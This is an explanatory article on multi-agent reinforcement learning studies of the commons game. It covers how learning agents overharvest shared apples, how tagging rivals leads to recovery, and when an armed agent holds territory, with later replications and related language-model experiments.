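# Territoriality and exclusion as learned responses to resource depletion in multi-agent reinforcement learning

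## What game do the agents play, and what makes them overharvest?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, several programs called agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Since 2017, researchers have used it to study an old problem from economics and ecology, which is what happens to a renewable resource when many users can harvest it and nobody limits how much each one takes. Simulated agents usually exhaust the resource. But if the rules let an agent temporarily remove a rival from play, the resource often recovers, and under some conditions a single agent keeps the others away from a patch and harvests there without using it up. Exclusion means keeping others from harvesting part of a resource, and a territory is an area that one agent, or a pair, harvests while keeping others out.

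The founding experiments appeared in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), by Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind. The team built a simple video game, the commons game, and let groups of agents play it thousands of times. Other researchers have since rebuilt it under the names Harvest and Commons Harvest. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a study of reputation among learning agents, uses much the same game.

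### Stock, flow and the common pool

The resource in the game models what economists call a common-pool resource. Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, used the term for a natural or man-made resource system that is large enough to make it costly, but not impossible, to keep people from using it. Whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. She distinguished the system, which is a stock, from the units people withdraw, which are a flow. For example, a fishing ground is a stock, and the tons of fish caught there are a flow. The stock lasts as long as people on average withdraw no more than it replenishes. If they withdraw too much from a living resource, they can destroy its capacity to produce anything.

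Users overharvest because each one bears only part of the damage they cause. A fisher who lands one more ton keeps the whole ton, while the damage to later catches is spread over everyone who fishes there. In the standard theory, as Perolat and colleagues describe it, users keep taking more as long as their gain exceeds their own share of that damage. A user who understands this cannot solve the problem by holding back alone, because that user gives up the harvest and still suffers from everyone else's. Ostrom added that when others can destroy the resource whatever one does, even people who have restrained themselves for years start to put little weight on future harvests.

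Real communities sometimes manage their commons well, and researchers have run laboratory experiments to find out how. The commons game adapts an experiment from *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen et al., 2010), in which participants earned money by collecting tokens from a shared grid. Tokens grew back faster when there were other tokens nearby.

### The rules of the commons game

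The game runs on a flat grid of squares, where some squares hold apples and others are blocked by walls. An agent collects an apple by stepping onto its square and receives a reward of 1 for it, with no reward for anything else. At every step, each agent takes one of eight actions: step forward, backward, left or right, rotate left or right, fire a beam, or stand still. Each agent sees only part of the map, through a colour image that covers 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side and turns with the agent.

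Tagging, which later papers often call zapping, means hitting another agent with the beam. The beam is 5 squares wide and reaches 20 squares in the general description of the game, but only 10 in the main group experiment. A tag removes its target from the game for 25 steps, a period called the time-out. It doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target cannot collect apples while it is away, and the tagger spends time chasing and aiming that it could have spent harvesting.

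In the human game, people could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues argued that a time-out is more realistic than a fine because it acts inside the game and not just on the scores. A referee in the reviews published by the NeurIPS conference (2017) did not see why this made it more realistic rather than just a different set of incentives. The objection has some force because a time-out, unlike a fine, reduces the number of agents harvesting, so the choice of punishment also affects how heavily the apples are harvested. In later versions of the game, the beam has other effects.

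An episode, one full play of the game, lasts 1,000 steps (the paper gives 1,100 in one place). The map then returns to its starting state with all its apples. Depletion is permanent within an episode but does not carry over to the next. Unlike a fishing village, the agents can strip the map hundreds of times and learn from having done so.

The regrowth rule makes the game a commons. At each step, an empty apple spot refills with a probability that depends on how many apples are within a radius of 2 squares. Later versions keep this idea but change the numbers. *SocialJax* (2025), a software suite for testing learning agents in such games, uses much lower probabilities.

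| Apples within radius 2 | Chance of regrowth per step, Perolat and colleagues | Chance of regrowth per step, *SocialJax* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| more than 4 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

With the 2017 regrowth rates, an empty spot with many apples nearby refills after about 10 steps on average. With only one or two apples nearby it takes about 100 steps, a tenth of an episode, and with none it stays empty until the reset. In the newer version, a spot with one neighbouring apple takes about 1,000 steps to refill. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable, because the same overharvesting does far more lasting damage in the newer one.

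### How each agent learns

Every agent in the 2017 experiments runs its own deep Q-network, or DQN, a learning algorithm developed for single players. The network maps the agent's current view to eight numbers, one for each action. Each number, written $Q(o,a)$ for view $o$ and action $a$, estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action now and the actions it rates highest afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now.

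Learning consists of correcting these estimates. The agent acts, receives a reward $r$ (1 or 0) and sees a new view $o'$. The algorithm then compares its old estimate $Q(o,a)$ with

$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(o',b),$$

that is, with the reward that came plus the discounted value of the best next action $b$, and adjusts the network to narrow the gap. To keep exploring, the agent sometimes acts at random. It does so at every step at the start of training, and the share of random steps falls gradually to one in ten.

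The agents learn independently, with no shared network, reward or messages. Each is rewarded only for the apples it collects, regardless of a rival's losses or the state of the orchard. An agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, depends only on what the agent sees at that moment, so it has no memory of earlier encounters. Each agent appears blue in its own view and all the others appear red, so it cannot tell one rival from another. It therefore cannot hold grudges, track reputations or make agreements. It spares an apple or tags a neighbour because similar actions in similar views have led to more apples for itself.

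Q-learning assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, but here they change for each agent because the others are learning too. An estimate that was accurate 500 episodes ago may be wrong now that the neighbours harvest faster. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) write in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that this instability often drives independent learners into greedy behaviour unless somebody changes the rewards. Perolat and colleagues knew that the algorithm's guarantees fail when several agents learn at once, but used it because they wanted to describe how such learners behave, not find the best way to train them. Their networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and one NeurIPS referee wondered whether the problem needed a neural network at all.

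### Why the last apples go

Under the regrowth rule, an agent can collect more apples over an episode by leaving some uneaten. For example, suppose five apple spots form a plus sign, far from any others, so that all five are within 2 squares of each other. With three apples standing, the two empty spots each refill with a chance of 0.05 per step, so a new apple appears about every 10 steps. With two standing, a new apple appears only about every 33 steps. An agent that always leaves three apples and eats the fourth whenever it appears could take roughly a hundred from this patch in an episode, while an agent that eats all five straight away gets only those five.

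Suppose a lone agent finds the patch with one apple left. Eating it brings a reward of 1 but leaves the patch permanently empty. If the agent leaves the apple, the patch takes about 60 steps on average to recover to three apples, then supplies about one every 10 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, those future apples are worth between five and six apples now, so the lone agent gains by waiting.

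Add rivals who between them take an apple from the patch in one step out of ten, whenever there is one to take. The spared apple will probably disappear before another has grown beside it. The same sum now puts the value of leaving it at about 0.7 apples, even on the generous assumption that the rivals stay away once the patch is back to three. Eating is the better choice, although it destroys a patch that could have fed everyone for the rest of the episode. (This is arithmetic on the published rule, with an invented layout and invented rivals, and the exact values mean little. The reversal is what counts.)

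*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), which uses a variant of the game with separate patches, calls the last apple in a patch an "endangered apple". A group that never eats these apples can harvest forever, but the reward for leaving one comes only after regrowth, and only if every player leaves it. In a later version of the game, described in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), a patch with one apple left can eventually recover completely, but a bare patch never does.

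The learners reach the same result through experience, without doing these calculations. When an agent in a crowd walks past a lone apple, a rival soon eats it and little reward follows, so the agent lowers its estimate of the value of walking past. Eating the apple gives it a reward of 1 immediately. To learn restraint, the agent would also have to link an empty patch late in the episode to a bite taken hundreds of steps earlier. In a crowd that link is weak, because the patch would most likely have died anyway.

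Game theorists usually illustrate this conflict with the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players chooses once between cooperating and defecting. Defecting earns a player a higher reward whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the commons game, either choice takes many moves, and an agent has to discover the moves that amount to restraint, such as turning away from a thin patch and coming back later. Researchers therefore call the game a sequential social dilemma. An agent can overharvest because it gains reward at the others' expense, or because it has never learned that apples grow back faster among other apples.

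Perolat and colleagues tested whether their algorithm could learn to harvest sustainably by training one agent alone. They used a map small enough that a single player moving at random sometimes harvests every apple. The agent's returns rose with training, and it ended up close to the best possible route, collecting apples slowly enough for the stock to last. The algorithm can therefore learn sustainable harvesting when one agent gets all the future apples. The groups, however, mostly played on a much larger open map, designed so that several agents could easily strip it but one could not. A lone agent there would have had little need for restraint. The comparison between one learner and many therefore changes both the number of agents and the map. Still, the single-agent result makes it hard to attribute the groups' overharvesting to an algorithm too crude to learn about regrowth.

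### Four measures of a group

Reward per episode is enough to track a lone learner's progress, but it is much less informative about a group. An agent's total may fall because others took the apples first or because the apples stopped growing back halfway through the episode. The same group total can also come from twelve equal shares or from one agent taking everything. Learning can even lower everyone's total. At one stage of the group experiments, agents that had learned to harvest collected less than they had when they moved at random. Perolat and colleagues therefore defined four measures of group outcome. One NeurIPS referee singled these out as among the most interesting parts of the paper, and later studies have kept them.

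In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of agents, $T$ the number of steps in an episode, $r^i_t$ the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, and $R^i$ that agent's total for the episode. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Efficiency is the total reward of the group per step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

The paper's text calls this an average over players, but the formula divides by time, so a value of 1 means the whole group collects one apple per step.

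Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality that adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. With $\bar{R}$ for the average of the agents' totals, it is

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{2N^2\bar{R}}\sum_{i,j} |R^i - R^j|$$

Equality is 1 when all agents collect the same amount and one twelfth when one agent out of twelve takes everything. It doesn't depend on the total collected, so a group in which everyone gets almost nothing can score very well.

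Sustainability is the average time at which rewards arrive:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}[t \mid r^i_t > 0]$$

A group that harvests at a steady pace through 1,000 steps scores about 500. One that harvests evenly until step 200 and then finds nothing scores about 100. The score is based on the timing of the harvest, not the state of the trees, so a group would also score highly for starting late.

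Peace is the average number of agents that are not in time-out:

$$P = N - \frac{\mathbb{E}[K]}{T}$$

Here $K$ is the total number of steps that agents spend in time-out during an episode. With twelve agents and no tagging, $P$ is 12, and each full time-out in a 1,000-step episode lowers it by 0.025. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) also divides by $N$, which gives a share between 0 and 1, so peace scores from the two papers need converting before they can be compared. The formula measures the average number of agents free to harvest, although the name "peace" suggests a measure of conflict. A fall in peace from 12 to 9 therefore means both that there has been a good deal of tagging and that, on average, three fewer agents are free to harvest.

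## Why does the resource recover once agents tag each other?

In their main experiment, Perolat and colleagues put twelve self-interested learners on the large open map and let all of them use the beam. The group's harvest started high, collapsed and then recovered, whereas the lone learner's returns had risen steadily with training. The researchers called the three phases of the group's harvest naivety, tragedy and maturity.

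### Three phases of training

The naivety phase lasted until about episode 900. At first the agents moved at random and ate whatever apples they happened to step on. They left most apples uneaten, so new ones grew back quickly, and the total harvest was already close to the highest the group would ever reach. The agents gradually learned to head for the denser clusters. As they improved, sustainability fell because they collected more of the harvest early in the episode, but a video of play after 100 episodes still shows plentiful apples to the end.

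Peace rose during this phase. Perolat and colleagues attribute this to learning: the agents found no benefit in tagging and quickly stopped. Some of the rise must also come from the training procedure, which makes random actions less frequent over time. An agent that picks among eight actions at random fires the beam in one step out of eight, so twelve such agents fire up to 1,500 shots in an episode. Once only one step in ten is random, accidental shots fall to about 150. Perolat and colleagues don't report how quickly the share of random steps fell, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from learning.

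Tragedy began at around episode 900, when the agents had all become good enough at harvesting to collect apples faster than they regrew. Sustainability dropped sharply, which reduced the total harvest. At its lowest, the harvest per episode was less than half what it had been when the agents moved at random. In a video from episode 1,100, the agents take the last apple about 500 steps in and spend the rest of the episode on a bare map.

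The recovery started at about episode 1,500. Agents first learned to tag when apples were very scarce, since removing a rival left the few remaining apples to the tagger. With more training, they also tagged when apples were less scarce, and eventually when apples were plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climbed back to slightly above their starting levels. In a video from after 3,900 episodes, the apples last the whole episode.

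However, after thousands of episodes of training, the agents harvested only slightly more than they had at the start, when they had learned almost nothing. It is also unclear how reliably the recovery happens. A NeurIPS referee asked Perolat and colleagues how many runs the training curves averaged and what their shading meant, but the caption in the published version gives neither detail.

### Why scarcity makes tagging pay

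A tag brings no reward of its own, so it benefits the tagger only if the tagger gains more apples from the rival's absence than it loses by chasing and aiming. Removing one rival hardly affects how much an agent can collect when apples are plentiful, but when few are left, that rival might otherwise take the next one.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had earlier tested this link between scarcity and tagging directly in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In their game, Gathering, two agents, each with its own deep Q-network, collect apples from a small area. An apple reappears a fixed number of steps after an agent eats it. Two hits from a beam remove an agent for a set period, but the hits themselves don't change either agent's reward. The researchers varied how long apples took to return and how long a removed agent stayed away. They trained agents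 for 40 million steps under each combination and counted how often the agents fired the beam while both were in play.

In Gathering, agents fired more when apples returned slowly and when removal lasted longer. If apples came back faster than one agent could collect them, the agents did not learn to attack, however much weight they gave to future rewards. When apples were scarcer, agents that gave future rewards more weight were more aggressive, although one might expect patience to favour restraint in a commons. Leibo and colleagues attributed the added aggression to the delay between removing a rival and enjoying the extra apples.

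Larger networks also led to more tagging. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to an apple, and Leibo and colleagues suggested that the extra capacity helped with the harder task. That difficulty may partly explain why tagging spread so late in the commons game. The agents needed a shortage of apples to make a hit worthwhile and enough practice to land one.

To find out what kind of conflict the agents faced, the researchers matched policies developed under mild and harsh conditions against each other. Where the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An aggressive agent could remove a peaceful one and take all the apples. Two aggressive agents tended to remove each other in turn, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had. Agents therefore had reason to attack out of fear of being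 the only peaceful player, as well as out of greed.

Apples in Gathering return on schedule however heavily the players harvest, so attacking a rival can change who eats them but cannot prevent a collapse that would never happen anyway. Gathering helps explain why agents in the commons game began tagging under scarcity, but the recovery has to come from a feature unique to the commons game, where regrowth depends on the apples left unharvested.

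### Fewer agents harvesting at a time

Perolat and colleagues attributed the recovery to a reduction in the number of active agents. When many agents are in time-out, the apples have more time to grow back, and the remaining agents can harvest freely with less risk of stripping the map. An agent tags others because it gets more apples that way, and the stock recovers as a by-product.

This explanation does not depend on territory, since it would work just as well if agents tagged each other in random places and never returned to the same patch. The evidence for territories in the 2017 paper comes from other experiments, including one in which only one agent had the beam. *Gossip Agents* describes the recovery as "the exclusion of competing agents", which is accurate in that a tagged agent cannot harvest anywhere for 25 steps. But when the time-out ends, no agent has gained control of any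 part of the map.

We can estimate from the published rules how much tagging this explanation requires. Each time-out removes an agent for 25 of its 1,000 steps, or 2.5% of the episode. Twelve agents have 12,000 agent-steps between them, so halving their average presence means removing 6,000, which takes 240 tags per episode. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of peace. These figures are illustrative, not counts from the experiment, and they assume that every time-out finishes before the episode ends.

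| Average number of agents in play | Tags needed per episode | Average time in play between an agent's time-outs |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 40 | 275 steps |
| 9 | 120 | 75 steps |
| 6 | 240 | 25 steps |
| 4 | 320 | 12.5 steps |

If an agent in play has a chance $h$ of being hit at each step, it spends a share

$$\frac{1}{1+25h}$$

of the episode in play. Halving the population therefore means a hit on each active agent about once every 25 steps, and a hit somewhere on the map about once every four. That is close to constant fighting. A reduction from twelve agents to nine takes half as many tags, and it could be enough if the group was only slightly too large for the map.

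Having fewer rivals could also make it more worthwhile for an agent to leave the last apple in a patch. In the invented patch of five apple spots, leaving it was worth only about 0.7 apples when rivals took an apple there in one step out of ten. If time-outs halve the rivals' visits to one step in twenty, the same calculation gives about 1.6 apples, and leaving the apple becomes the better choice. The calculation does not include the agent's own time-outs, which would lower the figure towards 1. Tagging could still help the stock both by reducing the number of agents harvesting and by making restraint more worthwhile for those that remain. The four group measures cannot distinguish these effects, since both would produce a later and larger harvest.

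The main evidence that tagging caused the recovery is a second run on the same map with tagging disabled. In that run, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability finished considerably lower than in the run with tagging. When agents could not remove each other, more practice at harvesting did not restore the stock as much.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer active agents, though. Disabling the beam removes time-outs, but it also frees the steps agents would spend aiming and gives them no reason to keep their distance from one another. A more direct test, which Perolat and colleagues did not report, would disable the beam and remove agents at random, for 25 steps at a time and at the same rate as in the mature group. If the stock then recovered to the same level, the drop in active agents would be enough to explain the recovery.

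An experiment that directly varied the number of agents provides some independent support. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* used Commons Harvest, from DeepMind's multi-agent game suite Melting Pot, and a different learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. The researchers started with one agent and added others step by step, training for 9,000 episodes at each stage. One agent alone achieved the highest total reward, and groups of two to four sustained good results in all five training runs. With five to seven agents, the harvest collapsed. Taking more apples increased rewards at first, but once all the agents did so, they stripped the map and everyone was worse off.

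On that map, the stock lasted with four players and was stripped bare with five, which fits the idea that a modest cut in numbers can be enough. But four permanent players differ from a larger group that averages four in play. Each of the four can expect about a quarter of whatever the group spares. If twelve agents take turns in time-out, each can expect only about a twelfth, so it has less reason to leave apples unpicked. Tagging may therefore have to reduce the number of agents in play further than a permanent cut would.

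### What taggers and non-taggers earn

The recovery doesn't show whether a group does best when everyone tags. Perolat and colleagues examined this with Schelling diagrams, which reduce a long game to one choice between two options and plot the payoff to each option against the number of players who choose one of them. Here the options were a policy that uses the beam and a policy that doesn't. The researchers estimated the payoffs by simulating games with different mixtures of the two, from twelve taggers to twelve non-taggers. According to the paper's appendix, the non-taggers were unable to tag, rather than having learned not to.

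The first diagram shows the incentives after 500 episodes, well before the collapse. Replacing any tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of all the other agents, armed or not, even though apples were still plentiful. Economists call this kind of effect on others a negative externality. Agents in the main experiment were nevertheless learning not to tag at this stage. Each agent responded only to its own reward, and when a time-out helped the apple stock, most of the benefit went to others.

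After 3,000 episodes, taggers earned higher returns than non-taggers in every mixture. Tagging had become the dominant choice, which means it gives a player a higher return whatever the others do. The only Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by switching alone, is therefore the one in which all twelve tag. However, the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers, though one referee who reviewed Perolat and colleagues' paper thought it peaked at six of each. Either way, the group does best when about half of its members cannot tag.

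One agent's choice now also affected the others differently. When the group had more than five non-taggers, turning another tagger into a non-tagger raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the non-taggers. This is plausibly because the remaining taggers faced one fewer competitor that could tag them, while the non-taggers now shared their apples with another agent that didn't remove any competitors.

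These results weaken the claim that conflict solved the dilemma. Perolat and colleagues put "solved" in quotation marks and described the outcome as a population below the environment's carrying capacity, the number of harvesters it can support. Conflict ended the collapse, and a group that tags is better off than one that uses up the resource halfway through the episode. But the agents learned to tag more than was good for the group. Five taggers may already have kept the number of active harvesters low enough, in which case further tagging only used up steps that the group could have spent harvesting.

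Agents that learn separately also cannot reach the better mixture. When there are seven non-taggers, each would earn more by tagging, but if all seven switched, the group would return to the equilibrium. Tagging eased the first dilemma, about how fast to harvest, but created a second, about whether to tag, in which the better choice for each individual again leaves the group with less than it could have.

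The diagrams compare only two kinds of policy, so they don't show what a group could earn by harvesting slowly without using the beam. Seven non-taggers is the best mixture of these particular agents, but another policy might do better.

### Has anyone reproduced the recovery?

The closest recent rerun did not show a recovery. As a baseline for its work on reputation, *Gossip Agents* trained ten independent deep Q-learners in the same kind of game, with a time-out beam and no information about reputation. It averaged ten runs of 10,000 episodes, far past the point where the 2017 group had started to recover. The harvest per agent peaked early at about 67 apples, then declined to roughly 50. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, which means the agents were taking most of their apples in the first half of the episode.

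This is evidence that giving learners a beam does not reliably produce the third phase. However, it is not an exact replication. The agents played on a different map in another team's version of the game, saw only five squares in each direction and used a different network design. A short view gives agents fewer chances to spot and hit a rival, so these agents may have tagged too little for the stock to recover. Any of the other changes could also be responsible.

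In the same study, agents in the groups with reputation received extra reward for good standing with the others. They lost standing if another agent saw them eat one of the last two apples in view or tag someone in good standing. They collected more than 110 apples each, over twice the baseline, and spent less time in time-out. When rewards discourage overharvesting, a group can keep its stock with less tagging than the baseline group used while depleting its own.

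With extra training, agents can also come to tag each other so much that it harms the group. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), a study of agents with built-in social motives, trained several kinds of learner in Commons Harvest for twice the usual time. Most barely changed, but one setting collapsed into what the paper calls "beam fights". These agents were not purely selfish, so the result is weak evidence of how often the 2017 learners would end up the same way.

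The stock can also fall and then recover without population reduction. In *$\alpha$-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), the number of apples on the board dropped early in training as agents learned to harvest, then rose and levelled off. The beam in that game moves the agent it hits to a random starting point and leaves it in play. The agents also pursue a fairness objective, which gave them another reason to spare the apples. Evidence for population reduction therefore has to come from comparisons such as the run without tagging, not from the shape of the recovery.

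*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models instead of reinforcement learners in a related game. Teams of five played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and kept written notes from one trial to the next. A hit sent an agent back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps, or 3% of a full trial, close to the 2.5% in the 2017 game. Every team exhausted the apples in every trial. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, made them last much longer than the other models did by waiting for regrowth. From the third trial onwards, though, most of its agents stopped waiting because they concluded that rivals would take whatever they spared. Tagging began to help in the 2017 game only after 1,500 episodes, so these teams may have stopped playing during the equivalent of the second phase.

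## When does an agent take a territory for itself?

When every agent can tag, the apples may recover without any agent holding territory. Perolat and colleagues ran a separate experiment to see whether an agent would learn to hold territory. They again trained twelve agents on the same large open map, but only one of them could tag. The other eleven could move and harvest as before but could not remove anyone.

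### One armed agent among twelve

The researchers measured each agent's range as the variance of its position, which is small when the agent stays near one spot. They plotted range against the number of apples collected. Each run used a different random seed and added one point for the armed agent and eleven for the unarmed ones.

The armed agents kept to a smaller part of the map than the unarmed agents and collected more apples per episode. Perolat and colleagues report that the armed agents used the beam to keep others out of a specific area, where the apples generally stayed plentiful. The unarmed agents stripped the apples from the area left to them, which was most of the map. In a video of a typical episode, the armed agent holds the lower left corner.

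The plot covers only range and earnings. The evidence for the exclusion and the healthy stock is the researchers' description and the video. The researchers don't report how often rivals entered the area, how many apples it held, or how many seeds the plot includes.

An agent can stay within a small range without keeping others out. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026), agents could either gather a wild plant or cultivate a more rewarding one by watering it and removing weeds. As they took up cultivation, they moved around much less, although others could still harvest the crop. In the commons game, depletion may also partly explain the unarmed agents' wide ranges, because an agent on bare ground has to keep walking to find apples. The share of an area's apples that goes to one agent would measure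 territory more directly.

Having fewer agents in play probably doesn't explain why the corner stayed healthy, though. Even 40 tags in an episode would lower the average number of agents in play by only one. The same time-outs also reduced harvesting on the rest of the map, which went bare anyway. The corner probably stayed healthy because of where the armed agent tagged its rivals, not just how often.

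### Why secure access favours restraint

Perolat and colleagues explain the result in terms of ownership. An agent with sole access to a resource, whether through a fence or some other means, receives the entire future harvest and so has a reason to protect the resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents, traces the analysis of this case to the economist Scott's 1955 work on a "sole owner", a single decision-maker who considers how harvesting now changes later yields.

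A sole owner also has reason to harvest some of the resource. In the classic model of a fish stock, the largest sustainable catch comes when the stock is at half the size its environment can support. The patch of five apple spots described earlier behaves similarly. When it is full, nothing can grow, and an agent that has the patch to itself gets the most from it over time by leaving three apples unpicked.

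A simple sum gives an idea of how secure the access has to be. (This is an illustration, not a result from the experiment.) Suppose a patch has one apple left, with five empty spots near enough for each to refill with a chance of 0.01 per step. Taking the apple yields 1 and finishes the patch. If the agent leaves it, about 0.05 new apples appear per step, and the agent eats each one as it comes. At every step there is also a chance $p$ that an intruder strips the patch, after which it yields nothing. An apple due $t$ steps from now is then worth $x^t$ of an apple today, where

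$$x = 0.99\,(1-p)$$

combines the discount factor with the chance that the patch survives the step. Adding up all future steps gives the value of leaving the last apple:

$$0.05\,(x + x^2 + x^3 + \dots) = \frac{0.05\,x}{1-x}$$

| Chance per step that an intruder strips the patch | Average time until that happens | Value of leaving the last apple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 4.95 |
| 1% | 100 steps | 2.46 |
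| 2% | 50 steps | 1.63 |
| 4% | 25 steps | 0.96 |
| 10% | 10 steps | 0.41 |

Eating the apple yields 1, so leaving it is no longer worthwhile once the intrusion rate reaches about 4% per step. This calculation ignores compounding regrowth. If the agent also left some of the new apples, the remaining spots would refill faster, so it could probably tolerate somewhat more intrusion, but still not much. With eleven rivals, a 4% rate means that each one strips the patch about once every 270 steps, or fewer than four times in an episode. The agent can remove an approaching rival if it is armed, but otherwise it can only try to eat faster.

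The armed agent has to learn all this by trial and error. Tagging rivals near a dense cluster tends to bring it more apples, and once rivals seldom reach the cluster, the agent also starts to benefit from sparing a lone apple. This is only a plausible account of how the learning went, because Perolat and colleagues did not trace the sequence during training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) predicts a similar order in a later version of the game, where agents would learn sustainable harvesting more easily if they first learned to exclude others.

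In the formula, impatience has the same effect as insecurity, since both lower $x$. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving the last apple is worth only 0.45 even when there are no intruders, so the agent does better to eat it. This agrees with a 1998 result by Sorger, cited in *Draining the Energy Commons*, that sufficiently impatient users deplete a resource. Hamon and colleagues found that small groups took up cultivation only when wild food was scarce and the agents weighted future rewards heavily. In larger groups, agents that exploited the others' work made cultivation unstable until the researchers added a way for successful behaviour to pass from one generation to the next.

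Perolat and colleagues simulated groups that mixed agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, but they did not report a run in which the only armed agent had the lower discount factor. Such a run would be useful because one agent may be too few to strip its territory, which would also explain the healthy stock. Ten empty spots, each with more than four apples nearby, together produce about one apple per step, and an agent can collect no more than that. Even an agent with no restraint might never run down the stock on ground that dense. If an impatient agent with the only beam also kept its territory healthy, keeping rivals out would be enough to protect the apples.

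Exclusion and "voluntary restraint", which *Gossip Agents* contrasts, can occur together in a territory, since an agent gains by sparing apples only if others don't take them. The published results don't show whether the armed agent ever spared a last apple, so it is unclear how much restraint it learned.

### Power or territory?

The armed agent can remove rivals, and no other agent can remove it. It would have this advantage even if it roamed over the whole map, so its higher return doesn't by itself show that holding territory is beneficial.

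Perolat and colleagues acknowledged that they "had to provide it with an advantage" to give an agent the chance to exclude others. They reported no territories on the open map when all twelve agents could tag, but they didn't publish the agents' ranges for that run. An agent therefore seems to need an advantage over the others to hold territory on open ground, although nobody has tested this directly.

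Equally armed agents would probably struggle there, because an agent sees nothing behind it and rivals can approach from any side on an open map. An intruder that slips past takes some apples, and if it is armed, it can also put the agent in time-out and have the patch to itself. In the illustration above, losing the patch about once every 25 steps was enough to make restraint pointless. Walls reduce the number of directions to guard, which is why the rooms in *Melting Pot 2.0* can be worth defending even though every player has a beam.

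The unarmed agents also couldn't recognise the armed one, because every other player looks red to them. In the reviews that NIPS (2017) published, one referee suggested letting agents see which others could tag, to find out whether they would form alliances or avoid each other. If unarmed agents learned to stay away from the armed one, it could hold its ground with fewer tags and spend more time harvesting. None of the referees asked whether its higher return came from its power to tag others or from holding territory.

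Several control runs could show whether the armed agent earns more because only it can tag or because it has a patch to itself. One would give the beam to a single agent but move that agent to a random place every 50 steps, so that it could never stay with a patch. If it still earned as much, its monopoly on tagging would explain the higher return. Another would remove the beam and use an invisible barrier to keep all but one agent out of a patch. If that agent did as well as the armed one and kept its stock healthy, sole access would be enough to explain the result. Removing agents at random would also show whether any part of the map stays healthy without a defender. To find out how unequal the group has to be before territories appear, researchers could arm two agents, then three, and so on up to twelve, and record every agent's range.

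No published study appears to have run any of these controls. The closest is *Fairness over Equality*, in which Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten independent Q-learners in Harvest, five with the standard beam and five with a wider one. Without added social motives, the agents settled into what the researchers class as defection, which covers eating the last apples and tagging agents that had done neither. Peace was low, and the agents with the wider beam tagged more effectively. So giving half the group a partial advantage did not lead to conservation. But each of those agents still faced nine others with beams, a much weaker position than being the only one with a beam. Demir and colleagues compared the two types by their apples, harvest timing, time-outs and tags, but not by where they went, so the study can't show whether any agent held a territory.

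*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) varied the agents' starting positions instead of their power. Two of four agents started near the apples and two farther away, and under one of the training methods the nearer pair earned more. Starting closer can apparently be an advantage even when the agents are equally powerful. But we can't tell from earnings alone whether the nearer pair kept the others out or simply got there first.

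Giving an agent power over a resource can speed up the resource's collapse if the agent can't exclude others. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four language-model agents drew on a shared pool of money. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to a ceiling of $120. When the agents had equal rights, most models kept the pool from running out for all twelve rounds. In another version, one agent, the king, chose last and could take everything that remained. Across the six models with detailed results, this reduced the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds by about 77% on average. With GPT-5, the pool survived all five runs under equal rights and none with a king.

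The king could take the whole pool, but it couldn't stop the other three agents from withdrawing up to $90 between them before its next turn. They could take anything it left before it could, and in that situation the calculation for the last apple favours eating. But insecurity can't be the full explanation. Every agent also received a quarter of whatever stayed in the pool, so by Borah's payoff rule, taking another $3 raised the king's payoff for the round by only $0.25. With GPT-4o, the pool lasted in every run, and in the run that Borah shows in detail, the king took little until the final round. Unlike the armed agent of 2017, these models did not learn from the game's rewards over thousands of episodes, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about that agent.

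## Does easier exclusion make outcomes less equal?

An agent with the only beam has an advantage before it learns anything, so we can learn little from its high earnings about how inequality arises among equals. In a further experiment, Perolat and colleagues let all twelve agents tag and compared four maps, each with four regions of apples. On the basic map, walls enclose every region and leave one entrance. The unequal map also has one entrance per region, but the apples in the top left region are closer together and so regrow faster. A third map adds two entrances to each region, and a fourth has no inner walls. The basic, third and fourth maps have the same arrangement of apples and differ only in their walls.

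A region with one entrance should be easier for an agent to guard than one with three entrances or one open on all sides. If exclusion causes inequality, the first two maps should give the least equal outcomes, and they did. Perolat and colleagues plot the spread of equality scores across runs but don't give the values in the text.

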